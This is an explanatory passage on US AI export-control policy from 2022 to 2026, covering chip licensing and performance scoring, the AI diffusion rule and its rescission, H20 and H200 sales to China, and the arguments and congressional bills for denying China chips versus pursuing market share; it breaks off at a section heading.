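# Denying AI technology or keeping market share: US AI export policy since 2025

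## What the United States controls, and how policy changed from 2022 to 2026

The United States government uses export rules and programmes to decide who abroad may buy, rent or copy American artificial intelligence (AI) technology. This policy covers the chips that train and run AI models, the machines that make those chips, access to data centres that use the chips and, at times, the models themselves. Most of it dates from October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China.

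Since 2025, US policy has moved between two strategies. A denial strategy limits a rival's access to advanced chips, computing services, chipmaking equipment or models to slow its AI progress. A market-share strategy promotes wide sales of American AI technology so that other countries build on it instead of on Chinese alternatives. The Commerce Department once announced measures advancing both on the same day. Much of the disagreement over which strategy to pursue is about transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect the economy and power between states about as much as the industrial revolution did, and how soon it will arrive.

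### AI chips and the firms that make them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training or running it consists mostly of multiplying grids of numbers, called matrices. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while a graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed to draw images on a screen, does thousands. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how Nvidia, the American market leader, adapted its GPUs to AI. In 2017, Nvidia added circuits that could multiply two four-by-four matrices and add a third in one tick of the chip's clock, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions.

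Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit computing power of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled about every 1.4 years, while memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between memory and processor, took more than three years to double. A chip can therefore sit idle waiting for data, so buyers care about memory as well as raw speed. Training a leading model takes many thousands of these chips linked together. Most of the export rules try to ration "compute", the computing power used to train and run models.

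The chip supply depends on very few companies. Nvidia designs its chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them, using processes tuned to Nvidia's designs. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Decades of know-how and the enormous cost of factories and machines protect TSMC and ASML from newcomers. CUDA, the software programmers use to run code on Nvidia's chips, also protects Nvidia, because code written for it is hard to move to a competitor's hardware. Nvidia's American rivals AMD and Intel have narrowed the performance gap, but not enough to cause a major shift in the market, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues.

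For a government that wants to control who gets compute, this concentration is convenient, since it has only a handful of companies to watch.

### How a licence works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the export rules. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which Commerce keeps a list of controlled items, requires licences for exporting them and investigates violations, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Other parts of the government sometimes draft the rules BIS issues. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau's announcement of its latest rule, credits the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

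An exporter first works out where its product falls on the control list, then looks at the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If these require a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, which reviews the application with other agencies. The outcome depends heavily on the review policy. BIS normally grants the licence under a presumption of approval, normally refuses it under a presumption of denial, and judges the application on its merits under case-by-case review. "Licence exceptions" let a company ship without a licence if it meets set conditions.

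A change in review policy can matter even when the licence requirement stays the same. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) estimated that this would add about 100 applications a year, since companies are more willing to apply when refusal is not the default.

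American law also applies abroad. Under the "foreign direct product" rule, BIS can control a chip made in Taiwan if certain American technology or software went into making it, or into the plant that made it. Many of these rules also treat a Chinese company's data centre in Europe as a Chinese buyer, because they apply according to where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The most important list of countries here is "Country Group D:5", which covers countries under an American arms embargo, including China.

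To decide which chips need a licence, BIS scores them. The main score, total processing performance (TPP), is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to hold each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to handle. The H200 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is:

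989.5 × 16 = 15,832

At 8 bits, the same chip runs twice as fast, at about 1,979 trillion operations a second. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 again gives 15,832. Multiplying by bit length prevents a chip from looking more or less powerful just because its maker quotes its speed at a different precision.

A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China, and a weaker one may need it too if it packs its computing power into a small enough area of silicon. The H200's TPP is more than three times that threshold. Nvidia designed the H20, another chip of the same Hopper generation, to stay below it. The H20 performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. But TPP doesn't measure memory, and the H20 kept very fast memory, which makes it more useful for running models than its TPP suggests. When BIS relaxed its policy on the H200, it capped TPP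 at 21,000 and memory bandwidth at 6,500 gigabytes a second.

### The controls of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed the first of these controls on 7 October 2022. It restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and equipment for making advanced chips, along with some kinds of help from American citizens and companies. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023) restates the agency's reasoning that AI models trained on such chips could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems. Nvidia responded with chips for China whose links to other chips were slow enough to fall outside the controls. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and rewrote the thresholds around total processing performance (TPP). It also extended the licence requirement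 to more countries from which buyers might pass chips on to China. Companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country now needed a licence wherever they operated, which was meant to stop them from training models in data centres built abroad. Licence applications for China faced a presumption of denial, while most others faced a presumption of approval.

The market-share objection dates back to the start of the controls. In a comment on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. BIS answered that it shared the concern about unilateral controls and meant to keep these as focused as possible.

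### The AI diffusion rule

The 2023 rule left much of the world free to buy American chips without a licence. In its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to close that gap with a system covering every country. BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or the AI diffusion rule, on 15 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it.

The rule required a licence to export the most advanced chips to any destination, but eased the requirement depending on where the buyer was based. The law firm Steptoe counts 19 low-risk destinations, 25 embargoed ones and a middle tier containing everyone else. The low-risk list in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) consists of the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Germany. Companies located and headquartered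 in those places could buy the chips without a licence after signing a certificate that they would not, among other things, pass them to outsiders or rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models. Licence applications for China and the other embargoed countries still faced a presumption of denial.

The middle tier was the new part. It took in about 120 countries, by Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, and each of them got a cap. BIS would presume approval until the chips it had licensed for a country since the start of 2025 added up to 790,000,000 TPP, and refuse applications after that. The cap ran to the end of 2027. In H200s it comes to:

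790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips

Because BIS set the cap in computing power, not number of chips, newer chips would have used it up faster. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after Hopper, scores around 36,000 on that measure, so the cap would have allowed only about 22,000 of them.

The rule let countries and companies exceed the cap in several ways. A government that gave Washington security assurances could have its allowance doubled, to almost 100,000 H200s. A single buyer could take up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, about 1,700 H200s, without a licence, which would have covered most universities and ordinary businesses. Large data-centre operators could apply to BIS for "validated end user" status, which required meeting its security standards. A "national" authorisation covered one country, while a "universal" one let a company from the low-risk tier build in many, provided it kept at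 least three quarters of its AI computing power inside that tier and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country.

The diffusion rule also introduced the first American export control on AI models. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying for the compute used to train it. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the control applied to closed weights, which the developer keeps to itself, for models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were exempt. BIS also exempted any closed model that took less compute to train than it would take to match the best open model, so each advance in open models would have exempted more closed ones. Licence applications for buyers from outside the low-risk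 tier faced a presumption of denial. The rule also covered models trained abroad on controlled American chips, and BIS warned cloud companies that if they trained such a model for an outside customer who then exported it without a licence, they could be party to the violation.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented these controls as protection for national security and foreign policy, and in the rule's preamble it described the targets as the most advanced models and large clusters of advanced chips. Beyond stopping smugglers, the rule was intended to restrict China's use of computing power in offshore data centres, as Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year in Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* notes. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* adds a second purpose, which was to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. That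 second purpose explains why the caps applied to countries that nobody accused of helping China. A cap on Chile or Kenya helps somewhat to limit diversion, but it does more to determine where AI infrastructure is built.

It is also why the rule was so unpopular. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were on the low-risk list, which left Poland and Portugal, both NATO allies, under the same cap as countries with no defence ties to the United States. The European Commission protested that all EU members should be able to buy American chips without limits. Nvidia publicly opposed the rule, as did other large technology firms, which complained that it hampered American business without addressing the security problem. Steptoe records that some AI companies publicly supported it. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* gives the critics'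 central prediction, that restrictions this broad would drive customers away from American technology and that competitors would fill the gap and in time catch up. The caps never came into use, so it is impossible to know whether this would have happened.

### From the May 2025 announcement to formal rescission

On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule and would replace it. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". According to the research firm Kharon, BIS also complained that the rule had damaged relations with dozens of countries by demoting them to "second-tier status". The announcement coincided with President Trump's visit to the United Arab Emirates and a partnership to build a five-gigawatt AI campus there, reportedly with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. The Emirates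 were in the middle tier, and a project of that size would have exceeded their cap several times over unless validated companies had owned much of it.

The same day the caps were dropped, BIS took a harder line on China in three guidance documents. One warned companies worldwide that using certain Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, could violate American law, because BIS presumed that someone had broken its rules in designing or making them. Another cautioned that supplying chips to train models for Chinese companies might require a licence. The third listed warning signs of diversion, such as a customer who had never ordered advanced chips before October 2022.

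BIS sent a draft of the replacement rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The diffusion rule was not enforced, but it remained law and stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. When BIS eased its policy on H200s in January 2026, it amended a paragraph that came from the diffusion rule. In May 2026 GAO, answering a request from Senator Elizabeth Warren, concluded that the promise not to enforce the diffusion rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

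This legal dispute had practical consequences. The diffusion rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad to a different section of the regulations, so exporters began asking whether non-enforcement of the rule had also suspended that requirement. BIS had to issue guidance at the end of May 2026 confirming that the requirement still applied (summarised in Holland & Knight, 2026).

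The formal rescission came in November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries' data centres. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where older texts have "AI", because an executive order changed the official term. BIS removed the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept a few parts, including the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and an exception for companies that manufacture them.

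### Two kinds of market share, and the sequence of events

"Market share" can mean share in China or share in third countries. Selling H200s to Chinese companies is meant to keep China's own developers on American hardware, while selling data centres to the Gulf or Southeast Asia is meant to keep other countries from buying Chinese hardware. The United States can pursue either policy without the other, as it did in May 2025, when it eased exports to third countries while tightening controls on China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) gives 8 December 2025 as the date Trump announced that the H200 could be sold to China itself. Under the rule that followed in January, a Chinese company's application for H200s could be judged on its merits if the chips were going to China, but faced a presumption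 of denial if they were going to a data centre in Malaysia.

The two also carry different risks. A sale to China gives compute directly to a rival, but Washington can count how much. Chinese companies may obtain or use chips sold to third countries, so the November 2026 rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The table also includes the term "American AI stack", which means chips, data centres, models, software and applications that American companies offer abroad as a package.

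| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 | BIS publishes the AI diffusion rule, with chip caps for most countries and a control on closed model weights |
| April 2025 | Washington requires a licence for H20 sales to China, in effect a ban |
| 13 May 2025 | BIS announces that it will rescind the diffusion rule and, until then, not enforce it |
| July 2025 | Washington reverses itself and tells Nvidia that it will license H20 sales to China |
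| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan, which calls for exporting the American AI stack to allies |
| 8 December 2025 | Trump announces that the United States will allow H200 sales to China |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS's rule on case-by-case review of H200-class chips for China takes effect |
| June 2026 | The government issues a directive on AI models |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS's rule on remote access takes effect and formally rescinds the diffusion rule |

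## The case for denying China advanced AI technology

People who want to keep advanced AI technology from China come from both American parties and from the AI industry. They include Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser when the 2022 controls took effect; Matt Pottinger, who was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term and now chairs the China programme at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank; and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

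All three objected when Trump allowed H200 sales to China. Sullivan told the New York Times, "This decision is nuts" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In an interview at Davos, Amodei compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'*, 2026). Pottinger told a House committee that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation (The Star, *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*, 2026).

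The nuclear comparison is loose, since most uses of an H200 are civilian. The reasoning behind it is that China is short of computing power and cannot make enough chips of its own, so selling it chips eases the shortage that holds its AI companies back.

### Why chips are the bottleneck

A company can use AI chips to train new models, run experiments on how to train better ones, or run finished models for users. A chip can do only one of these jobs at a time.

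Training alone takes a great deal of compute. Take a run of 10^26 operations, the diffusion rule's threshold for controlling model weights. If training gets 40 percent of an H200's top speed of 989.5 trillion operations a second, which is a fairly typical figure, one chip would need:

10^26 ÷ (989.5 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 × 10^11 seconds

That is about 8,000 years. To finish in 100 days, a developer needs about 29,000 H200s, or about 195,000 H20s at the same efficiency. A company with 30,000 H200s could do this, but could do almost nothing else for three months. A company with 300,000 could train the same model on a tenth of its chips and use the rest for experiments and customers. Researchers find better training methods largely by trying ideas on smaller models, and because many ideas fail, it helps to have enough chips to test more of them.

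Compute also limits how much a country can use a model it already has. Answering a question takes chip time, and an AI agent, a model that works through a long task by itself, can take far more. Two countries with equally good models could therefore run very different numbers of agents. If the agents do AI research, the country with more chips has, in effect, more researchers.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to refute much of this by releasing a model close to the best American ones, apparently at a much lower cost. Amodei replied that month in an essay, excerpted by AI for Less Suffering, a website that catalogues claims about AI. Developers had recently found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, could teach models to reason at length. Spending on the method was still so low, he wrote, that going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought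 huge gains, so a company with few chips could keep up for a while. Amodei expected this phase to end, because AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars.

DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Hopper chips. Maginative's *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls* reports Amodei's view that the mix of chips showed the controls were working. DeepSeek had bought some before the restrictions and others legally under them, and it may have obtained some through unofficial channels. But the mix also shows how much got through. Amodei's argument depends on the gap between 50,000 chips and millions, and on whether Chinese companies can close it with imports or domestic chips.

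Pottinger doubts that China can make enough chips at home. He called its lack of computing power and its "inability to produce chips at scale" the "crucial bottleneck" that keeps the United States ahead, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. Chinese factories cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so they print fine circuits with older ones, which takes more steps and spoils more chips. Amodei and Pottinger wrote in a joint newspaper article that Huawei's Ascend chips, China's best, were substantially less capable than the leading ones. Adam Segal's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The AI Balance of Power*, puts China's share of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025 at 15 percent, against about 75 percent for the United States.

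The controls on chips and chipmaking equipment depend on each other. Selling China finished chips relieves the shortage that the equipment controls cause, and selling it the equipment would help it end the shortage by making its own chips.

An imported chip adds less to China's total computing power if it displaces a Chinese one. The Trump administration hopes that Nvidia will take customers from Chinese chipmakers, in which case imports would partly replace Huawei's chips. But the Carnegie Endowment points out that Beijing has signalled it will make companies keep using Huawei's products and let foreign chips fill in what Chinese firms cannot produce. Huawei would then still sell all it can make, and every imported H200 would add its full capacity to China's total.

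Some evidence suggests that Chinese companies badly want the chips. Alibaba and Tencent reportedly pressed their government for access to H200s soon after Trump's announcement. The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* notes that, on the morning of the announcement, federal prosecutors in Houston publicised the disruption of a scheme to smuggle H100s and H200s to China. Amodei, quoted by the news site Rude Vulture, adds that the heads of Chinese AI companies have blamed the chip embargo for holding them back. A company that trails its rivals has a reason to blame the embargo, so the lobbying and the smuggling are better evidence than the executives' statements.

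Selling a chip to China may also leave one fewer for American buyers. If TSMC's factories are already running at full capacity, making more H200s for China means making less of something else. But the sale doesn't reduce American buyers' supply if there is spare capacity, or if they want only newer chips that use none of the same parts.

Critics say the controls backfired by driving China to build its own chip industry. Sullivan (2026) answers in *The Tech High Ground*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, that Chinese leaders had made this a top national priority, and spent heavily on it, before anyone in Washington considered the controls. That is a good answer to the claim that the controls started the effort, but it doesn't settle whether they sped it up, since a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has a new reason to help Huawei improve.

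### Reasons to hold China back, and which of them need a forecast

Even if compute is the bottleneck, the United States still needs a reason to exploit it. Supporters of denial give different reasons, some of which depend much more than others on when transformative AI arrives.

One reason to deny China advanced AI technology is to keep the United States ahead. In August 2022 Biden officials privately told Nvidia that it would need licences to sell China two of its best AI chips, the A100 and H100. Weeks later Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that the United States should seek "as large of a lead as possible", a phrase quoted in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). Washington had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead.

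In his 2025 essay, Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that if China could get millions of chips, the world would then become "bipolar", with two countries making extremely fast scientific and military progress. If it could not, only the United States would have such systems for a time, and it might make that lead last because AI can help build better AI.

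This reasoning depends on a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. An H200 chip sold in 2026 may help to build it if it arrives in 2028, but by 2045 the chip will have been scrap for many years and China may be making equally good ones. Segal cautions that superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in every field, "is not a given", and that it is difficult to estimate when new capabilities will emerge. The reasoning also assumes that a lead of months or a few years when transformative AI arrives would decide something important.

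The argument about military and cyber uses of AI does not depend on such a forecast, because the systems already exist. Sullivan lists logistics, intelligence analysis, finding weaknesses in computer networks and identifying targets, and writes that China is already using AI to get around American advantages such as battlefield awareness. Chinese civilian technology also reaches the military quickly. Segal describes a decade-old plan of "military-civil fusion" intended to speed the transfer of technologies like AI to the People's Liberation Army, and thinks there is little question that the Communist Party controls the relationship between companies and the state. Supporters of denial therefore give little weight to a Chinese buyer's promise to use chips only for civilian work.

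An army that wants to sort satellite images or plan supply routes may need only a small fraction of a country's chips, and it can get them before civilian users do. Denying China chips would then hurt Alibaba's customers long before it hurt the army. The military argument for denial is stronger for uses that take a lot of compute, such as running thousands of agents to search for software vulnerabilities, and for models that the armed forces could not train without a large civilian industry.

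Some supporters also think that delaying China would make AI development safer. Jordan Schneider, who hosts the ChinaTalk podcast, asked Amodei how someone who had warned for years about AI races could favour export controls. Amodei answered that his worry was a race in which the United States and China are "neck and neck at every stage". Each would then have reason to keep advancing the technology, he said, and basically nothing would stop them. A country with a clear lead can give up some of it to do more testing and security work.

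This argument holds no matter when dangerous systems arrive, but only if someone uses the extra time. In the same interview, Amodei counted three to five American companies near the frontier and one Chinese company. Holding back the Chinese company would leave the American ones racing each other. Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, comes close to conceding this point. The business site Quartz summarized it as saying that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down. Delay would therefore be worth much more if the government, or an agreement between companies, made American developers use their lead for safety.

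Sullivan also argues that more technological capacity would give Washington more leverage to secure agreements with Beijing on managing AI risks. He points to the two countries' 2024 agreement that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

His 2026 essay as a whole depends very little on timelines. He writes that the contest with China "has no end date" and does not see it as a race to a finish line. He argues that being first to a breakthrough is not enough if others deploy it faster. Chips matter to him because computing power speeds up almost every other field of science and military technology, and it would do so even if AI progressed slowly.

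He would also keep the controls on China narrow. Under this policy, which he calls "small yard, high fence", the government tightly restricts a few highly sensitive technologies. He thinks a full economic break with China would be unwise. He wants the US to gain market share almost everywhere else, so he supports government help to pay for American cloud services, chips and standards in other countries, especially where China already offers subsidised packages.

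### The bills in Congress

The GAIN AI Act of 2025 addressed concerns about American buyers. Its sponsor, the Indiana Republican Jim Banks, wanted chipmakers to make advanced AI chips available to American companies before exporting them to China or other adversaries. The Senate passed it, but negotiators dropped it from that year's defence bill. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Nvidia had lobbied for its removal with the White House's backing. Banks puts the company's spending at $5 million. The act never became law, but Banks claims partial success. A press release carried in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) credits the act with the core principles of the January 2026 rule on H200s.

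Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025 to challenge that policy, after Trump approved the H200 sales. Its main provision would give Mast's committee and the Senate Banking Committee 30 days to review and potentially block chip export licences, according to Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026). David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser, opposed the bill. Mast's committee still passed it on 21 January 2026, according to the Select Committee on China's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026).

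Banks presented the Senate version as support for Trump. In July 2026 he secured its place in the Senate's defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year. As WBIW sets out, it would write the existing ban on exporting the most advanced chips to China into law for 18 months. Less advanced chips could still go, but each export would need a licence, with no blanket approvals. Before granting one, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not:

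- undermine American supply or divert factory capacity
- violate existing rules on who may use the chips and for what
- let unauthorised parties use the chips remotely

The ban covers Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, but not the H200. So the bill that the denial camp has come closest to passing would leave in place, with more conditions, the decision to allow H200 sales, which Sullivan called "nuts". It would prevent the administration from going on to allow Blackwell sales.

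On 3 December 2026 the bill cleared a large obstacle. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach three bills to the final defence package:

| Bill | What it would do |
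|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and restrict remote access by Chinese companies |
| Chip Security Act | Have Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, after giving partner countries 150 days to align their own rules |

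The MATCH Act follows from the bottleneck argument, since a ban on chips achieves less if China can equip factories to make its own. Negotiators softened the bill so that ASML and others would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned from servicing them. As of 4 December, none of the three bills was law. Congressional leaders expected to release the defence package within days, and Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

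Scott endorsed the bills shortly before opening a hearing at which senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling. Scott said in the opening statement that the AI race "is not simply about market share" and that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

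### The objection that supporters have something to gain

Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and buys large amounts of compute, so controls that keep chips from Alibaba weaken a competitor and may leave more chips for Anthropic. Other American developers have the same interest. *With chip exports, the US-China AI race will go global* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that executives at leading laboratories expected H200 sales to bring them new competition from companies like Alibaba. Quartz criticizes Amodei's warnings more generally, describing them as coming from "a podium built out of venture capital".

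Former officials have a different kind of stake, because it would be hard for them to say that the controls had been a mistake. Sullivan is defending a policy he helped to create, as is Jon Finer, his deputy in the White House, who testified alongside Pottinger in January 2026. David Feith worked on technology at the National Security Council and is now at the Hudson Institute, another think tank. He told the Senate Banking Committee in June that export controls were important to preserving American advantages.

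Amodei has said that Anthropic has almost never lost a business contract to a Chinese model, according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026). He offered this as evidence of the American lead. It is also an answer, though not a very strong one, to the charge of self-interest, since a company has little reason to seek protection from competitors that rarely beat it. Chinese companies may be weak competitors partly because they lack chips, and the executives who spoke to Albergotti worried about what would happen once those companies had more.

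A better reply is that the other side has at least as much at stake. Nvidia earns money on every chip it sells to China, and Elizabeth Warren, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat, told the hearing that Huang and "his friends in the Trump administration" stood to make a lot of money from the sales. That doesn't make the supporters of denial disinterested, but it makes motives a poor way to choose between the two camps. Commercial interest also explains little of Warren's position, since she supports all three bills and says she wants to rein in the "unlimited development" of AI by American companies as well.

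## The case for keeping American market share

David Sacks, Howard Lutnick and Jensen Huang have been the main advocates for selling American AI technology widely. Sacks was Trump's chief AI adviser but had left the post by June 2026, and Lutnick is Trump's commerce secretary. Huang resigned as head of Nvidia in November 2026. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) links his resignation to scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, ten days before he testified in the Senate.

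Sacks judges the AI race by market share. If American companies have, say, 80 percent of the world market in five years, "it means we won", he told an audience in Pittsburgh in July 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*. If Huawei has 80 percent, in his view, America has gone badly wrong. In a video on Dailymotion, he says the company with the biggest ecosystem, meaning the most developers building on its products, wins a technology race. Senator Scott found this measure too simple.

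### Which chips, and for whom

For much of 2025 Sacks argued that the US should restrict AI exports to China but sell to the rest of the world. Restricting China "makes sense", he said in Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition*, but America should "saturate the global demand while we have this market to ourselves". Tom's Hardware quoted him warning that Americans would otherwise one day find that "Huawei is everywhere". He was arguing against the diffusion rule, and MeriTalk reported him saying that its supporters had treated diffusion as "a dirty word".

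In July 2025, Washington let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again. According to Lowe (2025), in *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*, Sacks still opposed selling China the best chips, but he called the H20 "deprecated" and wanted it to take market share from Huawei. On the same day, Commerce Secretary Lutnick described the H20 as Nvidia's "fourth best" chip. He wanted the United States to stay one step ahead of what China can build and sell enough that Chinese "developers get addicted to the American technology stack", according to Rabello (2025), in *Lutnick*.

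The H20 may not have been a step ahead of Huawei's chips. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Huang in April 2026, put the performance of Huawei's Ascend 910C at a third to a half of the H200's, which would be a TPP of roughly 5,300 to 7,900. The H20's TPP is 2,368, and its attractions were its fast memory and Nvidia's software. In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's TPP. A policy of staying one step ahead sets no fixed limit on the performance of the chips sold to China, because every improvement at Huawei becomes a reason to sell a better one.

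The administration's written strategy, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), did not go this far. It was published eight days after those interviews, and its export chapter calls for selling the full American AI stack to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". It describes failing to meet their demand as an "unforced error" that would send them to America's rivals. Under the plan, the Commerce Department would collect proposals for complete packages from groups of companies, and bodies such as the Export-Import Bank would help arrange deals that met American security requirements.

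But the same chapter calls denying compute to adversaries a matter of national security. It proposes checking the location of advanced chips, watching more closely for diversion, and controlling the component systems inside chipmaking machines, many of which existing rules left out. It also says Washington should use the foreign direct product rule and tariffs against allies that sell China what American companies cannot. The White House's summary page, *America's AI Action Plan*, lists seven headings for the chapter, of which one is about promoting exports and three are about tightening controls.

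The think tank CNAS (2025) saw the plan as a shift from restricting American technology to promoting it, which fairly describes the policy towards third countries. But the chapter does not call for selling chips to China, so the administration never adopted a pure market-share strategy. Sacks, Lutnick and Huang argued for sales to China elsewhere. Their case combines four arguments that depend on different assumptions.

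### Software lock-in

Most AI researchers write their programs in general-purpose frameworks, and other software translates those programs into instructions for a particular chip. To make a model run fast, engineers also write "kernels", short programs for common operations such as multiplying matrices, and tune them to the chip's memory and circuits. Nvidia and its customers have spent nearly two decades building such code in CUDA. A company that switches to Huawei's chips has to replace the CUDA code it relies on, find new bugs and retrain its engineers.

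Huang thinks this matters most in China because about half the world's AI researchers are there. In an interview reported by Fortune (2025), he said it would be "a mistake to not have those researchers build AI on American technology". He told Patel that Chinese companies publish many of the best open models, and that if their developers use Nvidia chips, the models will run best on Nvidia chips in every country that adopts them. He said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first.

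Patel replied that developers can switch, noting that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Google. He added that Teslas and iPhones sold well in China without locking anyone in, and that Chinese companies now make very successful cars and phones. Huang answered that programmers can't switch overnight the way drivers can change car brands, and pointed to how long users have stayed with x86 and ARM, the two main designs for ordinary processors. He said that moving a model between chips, as Anthropic does, takes a lot of work, and that customers in the Middle East or the global south want something that works out of the box.

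That answer is convincing for small customers but less so for Alibaba or DeepSeek, which have plenty of strong engineers and could do what Anthropic does. Those are the companies Lutnick most wants to keep dependent. AI models are also getting better at rewriting code for different hardware, which should make leaving CUDA easier over time.

Lock-in in China also depends on Beijing tolerating it. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* asks how addicted to American chips China would be willing to become, and whether the United States could use the addiction later. Chinese companies can keep running the chips they already have after a cut-off, so the threat applies only to future purchases. A cut-off also gives every Chinese buyer a reason to prepare for the next one. Washington blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed itself in July, which gives customers reason to doubt that they can safely depend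 on American chips. Lock-in is easier in third countries because few of their governments are trying to build a complete replacement for Nvidia.

Where lock-in works, it protects the American chip business but doesn't settle who has the best models, and its supporters disagree about whether that counts as winning. Huang told Patel that a Chinese model that runs best on American chips is good news, while Sacks counts a world full of DeepSeek models as part of losing. When Patel asked how it would help America if a Chinese model running on Nvidia hardware were the first to find security holes in American software, Huang conceded, "It's not good. So let's not let it happen."

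### Revenue that pays for research

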